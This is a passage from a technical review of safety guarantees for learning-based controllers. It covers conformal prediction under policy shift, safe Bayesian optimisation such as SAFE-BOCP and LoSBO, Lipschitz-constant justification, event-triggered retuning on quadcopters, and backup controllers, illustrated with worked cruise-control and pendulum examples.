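An engineer who knows how the distribution has shifted can reweight old data to match the new distribution. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) credits this extension of conformal prediction to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues. Suppose a controller chose a gain of 0.30 on 90 drives and 0.35 on 10, and a new controller will choose 0.30 with a probability of 10 per cent and 0.35 with a probability of 90 per cent. Each old drive at 0.35 gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each at 0.30 gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weights sum to 100, so if one of the ten drives at 0.35 violated the constraint and none at 0.30 did, the estimated violation rate for the new controller is 9/100, or 9 per cent.

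The estimate effectively rests on ten drives. If the old controller had never used a gain of 0.40, no weighting could show what happens at that gain. Most feedback rules apply a single force in each state, so two different rules may have almost no actions in common. Weighting works best for controllers that choose partly at random and often choose the same actions as each other.

Prinster and colleagues use the weights to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. Starting with a low cap, which keeps the new policy close to the safe one, they raise it until the weighted violation estimate, with an allowance for the worst outcome of the next action, would exceed a chosen limit α. If each violation costs 1 and each safe action costs 0, the average violation rate is at most

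α + max(α, 1 − α) · s

where s limits how much the chosen cap changes, on average and in relative terms, when one data point is replaced by another. With α = 0.2 and s = 0.05, the bound is 24 per cent.

A similar theorem in the same paper requires a Lipschitz condition on the unknown losses. The version for policies instead requires the action probabilities to change smoothly with the cap, and capping the ratio ensures that they do. The designer can verify this condition more easily because it concerns the controller rather than the environment. But the policy version also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the weights are exact, while Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights in practice.

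Their experiments also allow far more violations than a safe controller could, since a car, for example, may crash if it violates its constraint. One experiment limited violations to 20 per cent while choosing training data. Another used synthetic sequences that imitate the design of biological molecules, where an infeasible proposal only wastes a sample. More than 80 per cent of proposals there became infeasible without the method, and violation limits above 60 per cent improved the final result.

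*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that a new policy changes how often the system visits each state, but not the distribution of prediction errors in a given state. It divides the states into regions and widens the conformal bound in each one to allow for the remaining shift. The assumption is reasonable if the state contains everything that affects the error, but it fails if a pedestrian reacts to something outside the recorded state, such as how the car behaved a few seconds earlier.

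### Adding a margin for the change of policy

When the effect of a policy change is unknown but limited, the designer can add a margin for it. In an earlier paper, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, work in episodes. In each one, they run the current policy many times and calculate a conformal radius q around the predicted path of a pedestrian or another vehicle. The radius r for the next policy must satisfy

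r ≥ q + b · (change in the policy)

where b limits how far the other agent's path can shift per unit of change in the controller's inputs. The change in the policy depends on r itself. If it is at most proportional to the change in radius, and κ is the product of b and that proportionality constant, the smallest radius that satisfies the resulting condition is (q + κr₀)/(1 + κ), where r₀ is the current radius and q is no larger than r₀.

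In their drone simulation, r₀ was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius had fallen to about 1 metre.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared using this margin for policy changes with simpler rules in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They wanted the pedestrian to stay within the radius in at least 90 per cent of runs. With the margin, coverage stayed at or above this target while the radius shrank. When they recalibrated every episode without the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes. A bound calibrated only once also had almost no coverage. In the drone test, every rule avoided collisions, which they attribute to the other drones having learned to avoid them. The car test is therefore better evidence that the margin matters.

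However, b comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and for the pedestrian's reactions, so the method relies on the kind of assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid. A pedestrian who waits for a fast car and crosses in front of a slow one may change behaviour abruptly at some speed, in which case no Lipschitz constant is valid. The method also needs a first radius that is already safe. Each episode has a 5 per cent chance of an unlucky calibration, and after 20 episodes these chances could add up to 100 per cent, so the theorem then gives no confidence that every episode was calibrated correctly.

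The 2026 paper extends the approach to barrier and Lyapunov functions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues again use the sensitivity of the system's trajectories to limit how much the model error can grow at each policy update. They believe their safety and stability guarantees are the first for such controllers to account for the shift.

### Controlling a rate of violations

Online conformal methods widen their bounds after an error and narrow them after successes to keep the long-run error rate near a target, without predicting how the distribution will shift. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such bounds to plan around moving agents. Controlling the long-run error rate does not give the probability that the next action, or a whole run, is safe.

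SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023), keeps SafeOpt's Gaussian process but needs no norm bound. The designer chooses the fraction α of trials that may be unsafe, and the algorithm uses online conformal prediction to adjust the multiplier β in the error bound μ ± βσ to stay within that fraction.

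In the version for exact measurements, the algorithm keeps a score that rises by η(1 − a) after a violation and falls by ηa after a safe trial, where η is a step size and a is slightly stricter than α. The multiplier is zero when the score is zero or less, rises with the score, and becomes infinite when the score reaches 1. An infinite multiplier leaves only the initial safe set, where no violation can occur. The score therefore never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a), and since every violation raises it, this bound limits the number of violations. The proof works for any constraint function, including one with jumps.

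Suppose the engineer allows violations in 10 per cent of 20 trials, uses η = 2 and starts the score at zero. The published formula gives a = 0.026, so a violation adds about 1.95 to the score and a safe trial subtracts about 0.05. After one violation, the score stays at 1 or higher until the end. The algorithm then returns to the initial safe set for all remaining trials, so at most one violation can occur, although the engineer allowed two.

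But before that violation, the multiplier is zero, so the algorithm may try any gain whose predicted margin is not negative. In the cruise-control example, the reading of 1.0 at a gain of 0.30 gives a predicted margin of 0.01 at a gain of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 1.00, so SAFE-BOCP would permit a gain of 0.90 on the next trial. Its guarantee would still hold even if the car crashed, because one crash in 20 trials is within the permitted rate. The guarantee also assumes that the engineer can return to a safe setting after a violation, which may be impossible if the car is wrecked.

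Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic functions of one input. The table gives approximate results for 20 trials in which SAFE-BOCP had a permitted violation rate of 10 per cent. Performance is the value of the final setting as a share of the best safe value.

| Kernel | Method | Violations | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | SafeOpt, valid norm bound | none | 83% |
| Correct | SAFE-BOCP | below 10% | 84.5% |
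| Length scale three times too long | SafeOpt | above 10% | higher than SAFE-BOCP |
| Length scale three times too long | SAFE-BOCP | below 10% | 87.5% |

SafeOpt avoided all violations and lost only about 1.5 percentage points of performance when its assumptions held. SAFE-BOCP is most useful when those assumptions are doubtful and the designer can tolerate some failures.

With noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP also counts a trial as a violation if its reading is only slightly above zero. For 25 trials, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, any reading below about 0.26 counts as a violation. The algorithm therefore still needs a bound on how often large measurement errors occur, or noise samples from which to estimate one.

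### How many trials a rare failure requires

For a car, even a 1 per cent failure rate would be far too high, and showing that a rate is much lower takes a great many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the limit is approximately

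p ≤ 3/n

After 300 drives without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The Beta distribution for new runs gives the same limit when k = 0. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The table compares this with the smallest number of errors needed for a finite conformal bound, and with the simpler scenario bound for five decision variables and β = 10⁻⁶.

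| Target failure rate | Trials without a failure | Conformal calibration errors | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99 | 3,764 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 999 | 37,632 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 999,999 | about 37.6 million |

Three million ten-minute drives would take about 57 years of continuous driving. The drives must also be independent and representative of later use, so repeated drives on the same dry road provide little evidence about a winter journey. If the engineer changes the controller, all the drives must be repeated, because the earlier ones tested the old controller.

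A designer can avoid collecting so many trials by assuming a shape for the tail of the error distribution. If errors are Gaussian, the probability that an error is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean is about one in a million. If they follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is about 1 in 530. Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, finds that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate for such rare events. A few hundred ordinary errors provide little information about events this rare, so the estimated probability depends largely on the assumed shape of the tail.

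## Justifying and monitoring the assumption in a deployed system

Data alone cannot give an upper limit on an unknown slope, so an engineer has to derive the constant for a particular machine mostly from knowledge of how the machine works, and then watch for signs that it is wrong.

### Where a constant can come from

Physical laws give the strongest grounds for the assumption. For example, the formula for the car's resistance gives a Lipschitz constant of 50 at speeds up to 40. If the true coefficients could be 20 per cent higher, the constant has to be 60. It can still be too low if the formula omits an effect. With a headwind of 10, air drag depends on v + 10 instead of v, and the headwind and higher coefficients together raise the constant to 72.

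The margin as a function of a controller gain rarely has such a formula. For tuning problems, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) suggest a sensitivity analysis or simulation data in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*. A sensitivity analysis differentiates the model's predicted motion with respect to the gain. Suppose a car's speed is 4 units above its target, and a controller with gain θ reduces this excess at a rate of θ times its current value. The excess after time t is then 4·exp(−θt). Its derivative with respect to θ is −4t·exp(−θt), which never exceeds about 1.47/θ in size.

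This limit is about 1.5 at a gain of 1 but about 7.4 at a gain of 0.2, so an engineer who analyses only one gain can badly underestimate the constant. A cruder bound, which uses only the size of the model's derivatives, covers all gains up to 1. But it doesn't account for the controller damping the excess, and over ten seconds it gives about 88,000.

Fiedler and colleagues also name high-fidelity simulation as a source, and leave practitioners to judge each case. An engineer can simulate heavy loads, worn tyres and wet roads, and take the largest slope over all runs. That slope covers only the conditions the engineer thought to include, and the difference between the simulated and the real car still needs its own constant.

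On a test bench, an engineer can push a component to its limits without endangering the rest of the machine. Suppose a brake actuator's force changes by at most 1.2 units per unit of command, and the car's margin changes by at most 5 per unit of force. The margin then changes by at most 6 per unit of command. The bench test establishes only the 1.2 bound, and only for a new brake at laboratory temperature.

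### A test car and a quadcopter

Menn and colleagues tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra that followed a path around a closed track at up to about 55 km/h. They extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own Lipschitz constant. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the path. It also had to keep its turning rate below 0.2 radians per second after the software simulated a sudden sideways offset of 1 metre.

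For the simulations, they estimated the constants from a grid of points combined with domain knowledge, and used 10 for the path error and 3 for the turning rate. For the real car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation:

| Test on the car | Constant for path error | Constant for turning rate | Laps | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 4 | 1.5 | 15 | 70% |
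| Three parameters | 10 | 1.5 | 13 | 28% |

Menn and colleagues rescaled each parameter to between 0 and 1, so a Lipschitz constant of 4 means that moving the parameter by a tenth of its range changes the largest path error by at most 0.4 metres. A steering engineer can judge whether that is plausible, but could hardly do the same for an RKHS norm. However, they do not explain why a constant of 1.5 was enough for the turning rate on the road when they had used 3 in simulation.

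Neither test violated a constraint. This only weakly supports the constants, because a version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints also violated none when Menn and colleagues ran it on the same task in simulation.

A communication fault also sent the algorithm some false readings, which the researchers later corrected using the car's logs. They conclude that the method was robust to these errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because it covers only readings within the noise limit E.

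Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, used a Gaussian process to tune four gains of a small quadcopter's position controller. They took the length scales from simulation and the noise level from measurements on the real quadcopter. They had the least evidence for the multiplier β, the constant that most directly determines safety. They set it to 2 because other researchers commonly do and a more cautious value would have slowed learning on a limited battery.

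### Readings that expire

Wear can make old readings invalid even if the Lipschitz constant is still correct. Suppose the engineer established a margin of at least 0.9 at a gain of 0.30, and wear has since lowered the margin by 0.3 at every gain. The slope is unchanged, so L = 5 is still valid, but the old reading would lead the engineer to certify gains up to 0.48 when only those up to 0.42 are certain to be safe. An engineer who knows that wear lowers the margin by at most 0.01 per day can subtract 0.3 from a reading that is 30 days old, but this daily limit must also be justified.

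Holzapfel and colleagues tested an abrupt change by reducing the gains of the quadcopter's attitude controller, which has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong value for the moment of inertia. In simulation, they multiplied the gains by 0.65. A version of SafeOpt that kept exploring after the change crashed in all 50 runs because it still treated its old safe set as safe. A version that had already settled on one controller never crashed.

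Event-Triggered SafeOpt compares each new result with the model's prediction. If the two differ by too much, it returns to a backup controller, discards the old data and starts exploring again. On a real quadcopter, with the attitude gains multiplied by 0.40, both versions of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, while the new algorithm never crashed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a method with a 20 per cent chance of crashing on each run would still complete ten runs without a crash about 11 per cent of the time.

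The alarm goes off when the difference between result and prediction exceeds

¾√ρ · σ + a noise term

where σ is the model's uncertainty at that setting and ρ grows slowly with the number of rounds. With typical choices, √ρ is about 4 by the ninth round, so the alarm requires a difference of about 3σ. But the algorithm may try any setting whose predicted performance minus 2σ is still acceptable. At the edge of the safe set, performance can therefore drop below the limit without triggering the alarm. There may still be time to react, because the limit lies above the level at which the quadcopter crashes.

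Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can be large during exploration, when the algorithm tends to select uncertain settings. In their experiments, they changed the system only after the algorithm had finished its initial exploration, when the alarm is much more sensitive. Their safety proof assumes that the algorithm detects every relevant change.

### When the refuting observation is the accident

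The difference-quotient test checks an assumed Lipschitz constant L by raising an alarm when two readings differ by more than L and the noise limit allow, but the alarm is useful only if it comes before an accident.

Suppose the true margin at a gain of 0.30 is 0.9 and falls with a slope of −10, but the engineer assumes L = 5. From the test drive's reading of 1.0, with an error of at most 0.1, the engineer then concludes that any gain up to 0.48 is safe. If the engineer tries 0.48, the true margin is −0.9. The reading at 0.48 proves that L = 5 is wrong, but only after the car has violated its constraint.

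If the engineer tries 0.35 instead, the true margin is 0.4 and the trial is safe. The reading is at most 0.5, so the engineer can conclude that the margin is at most 0.6. If L were 5, the margin would be at least 0.65. The trial therefore refutes L = 5 whatever the error in the new reading.

More generally, let m be the margin at the tested gain, r the size of the step and −s the true slope. The step is safe if sr ≤ m. The new reading is at most m − sr + E, and the engineer has to allow for a further error of E. Refutation is therefore certain if

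m − sr + 2E < m − Lr

or, rearranged, if s > L + 2E/r. With m = 0.9, E = 0.1 and L = 5, this gives:

| Step r | Safe if the true slope is at most | Certain to refute L = 5 if the true slope exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 25 |

At the largest permitted step, 0.18, any slope steeper than 5 causes a violation. Smaller steps are safe for much steeper slopes but reveal less. Comparing later readings with the first one partly makes up for this. If the true slope is −8, a step to 0.35 may reveal nothing, but a second step to 0.40 is still safe and certain to refute L = 5. If the slope is −6, the margin reaches zero at 0.45, but refutation is certain only beyond 0.50. With an error limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1, a total distance just over 0.04 would guarantee refutation.

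Early detection also requires spare margin. For a slope of −10, a step must be longer than 0.04 to guarantee refutation and no longer than m/10 to be safe, where m is the margin at the tested gain. If m is 0.4 or less, no step meets both conditions. A tuning algorithm often ends up in this position because the best settings tend to lie near the safety boundary.

Small steps still require a regularity assumption. A step of 0.05 is safe only if the slope is no steeper than 18, so the engineer is in effect relying on a Lipschitz constant of 18 for safety and using 5 only to trigger an alarm.

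Delayed results require even smaller steps. Menn and colleagues did not stop the car between laps, so their algorithm had to choose each new setting before it had the result of the current lap. A refutation then arrives after the next trial has begun. If the engineer in the example had already moved from 0.35 to 0.40, the margin would be −0.1. Two consecutive steps would have to total no more than 0.09.

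After a refutation, it is safer to keep only the gains 0.30 and 0.35, whose safety follows from their own readings and the noise limit, than to raise L just enough to fit the data. If the reading at 0.35 is 0.5, the smallest L that fits is 6, and the first reading would then certify gains up to 0.45, where the true margin is −0.6. LoSBO doesn't cut back to the two measured gains, because its safe set never shrinks. If the cause was wear instead of a wrong L, even the reading at 0.30 may be out of date.

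### Shrinking the safe set while the system moves

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2019) uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the states from which a controller can keep the system safe against the worst disturbance within an assumed bound. The framework needs only approximate knowledge of the dynamics and works with any learning algorithm. During operation, the system compares measured disturbances with the bound. If they conflict, a moving system can't stop to wait for a new analysis, so it enlarges the unsafe set to include the current state and adjusts the controller.

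Suppose a car approaching a wall can brake at 5 m/s², and the engineer assumes that wind and road slope reduce this by at most 1 m/s². The car can then brake at 4 m/s² or more, so at speed v it can stop if its distance p from the wall is at least v²/8. For any positive c, the smaller set p ≥ v²/8 + c is also invariant, because braking at 4 m/s² or more prevents p − v²/8 from falling.

Suppose the car measures a disturbance of 1.5 m/s² while it is 3 metres further from the wall than v²/8. The controller sets c = 3 and starts braking immediately. If the disturbance is 1.5 m/s² everywhere, the car needs a distance of v²/7 to stop. The extra 3 metres are enough up to about 13 m/s, but at 20 m/s the car would need about 7. Shrinking the set restores the proof only if the assumed bound holds along the new boundary. Otherwise it only gives the car spare distance, which may not be enough.

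This kind of validation starts with the smallest candidate unsafe set, so the system has the most freedom before it has gathered any evidence. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) instead starts with a conservative safe set and updates it as the robot learns about its dynamics. This restricts the robot more at first but leaves it more room to discover an error safely.

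### Switching between models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare several models in advance. A *verification-preserving model update* changes a model, its controller and its safety proof together, so every version has a computer-checked proof. During operation, the system discards any model that an observation contradicts and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

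In the cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor p multiplies the commanded acceleration. Suppose p could be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the car is approaching the one ahead at 20 m/s and can command braking of up to 4 m/s². It needs a gap of 100, 67 or 50 metres respectively, so at first it must keep 100. If a command to brake at 1 m/s² produces a deceleration of 0.75 m/s², p must be 0.75 and 67 metres are enough. Because each model is a formula, this gentle test also determines how the car will respond to hard braking, more precisely than a Lipschitz constant would allow.

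The theorem requires one of the initial models to be accurate. If p is actually 0.4, an accurate measurement contradicts all three models. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The theorem's assumption rules out this case, but a real controller would need a separate rule for it.

Fulton and Platzer report no safety violations in 1,000 simulated training episodes, and 204 fewer crashes than with an earlier method. They do not test what happens when every model is wrong.

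### What a backup controller assumes

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe range of settings to reach a better safe region. GoSafe (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can do so by trying a possibly unsafe setting and switching to a backup controller if necessary. It first learns the states from which each backup controller can keep the system safe. During a risky trial, it monitors the state and switches when the state reaches the border of this set of states.

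GoSafe's safety theorem assumes a known norm bound, light-tailed noise, known Lipschitz constants for both controller settings and starting states, and continuous monitoring, so the backup controller depends on the same kind of assumption as the exploration it is supposed to protect. Suppose tests show that a backup controller for a pendulum keeps a safety margin of 0.9 when it takes over at the upright position. With an assumed Lipschitz constant of L = 5 per radian, GoSafe treats the backup as safe up to 0.18 radians from upright. If the margin actually falls by 10 per radian, the backup works only up to 0.09 radians, and GoSafe may switch to it too late.

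Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, using a fixed β of 3. They measured the state 50 times per second, so a pole rotating at 5 radians per second would move 0.1 radians between measurements. The switch must therefore happen some distance before the border, and choosing that distance requires a bound on how fast the state can change.

In the pole-balancing experiments, the system switched controllers when the lower bound on the remaining distance to the angle limits fell below 1 radian, although these limits are only about 1.57 radians from upright. The pole never fell in any run, but this generous margin may have contributed as much to that result as the error bound. A comparison method that tolerates failures had ten in one run and seven in another, though it also used a length scale ten times longer for the controller settings.

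A backup controller is more reliable if it is not justified by the same learned model. Holzapfel and colleagues used the gains supplied with their quadcopter's firmware as the backup. They still had to assume that these gains are safe after every possible change, and that the quadcopter survives with its current gains until the switch. A backup can also fail because of the same change that triggered the alarm. If worn brakes trigger a car's alarm, an emergency stop planned for new brakes may end in a collision.
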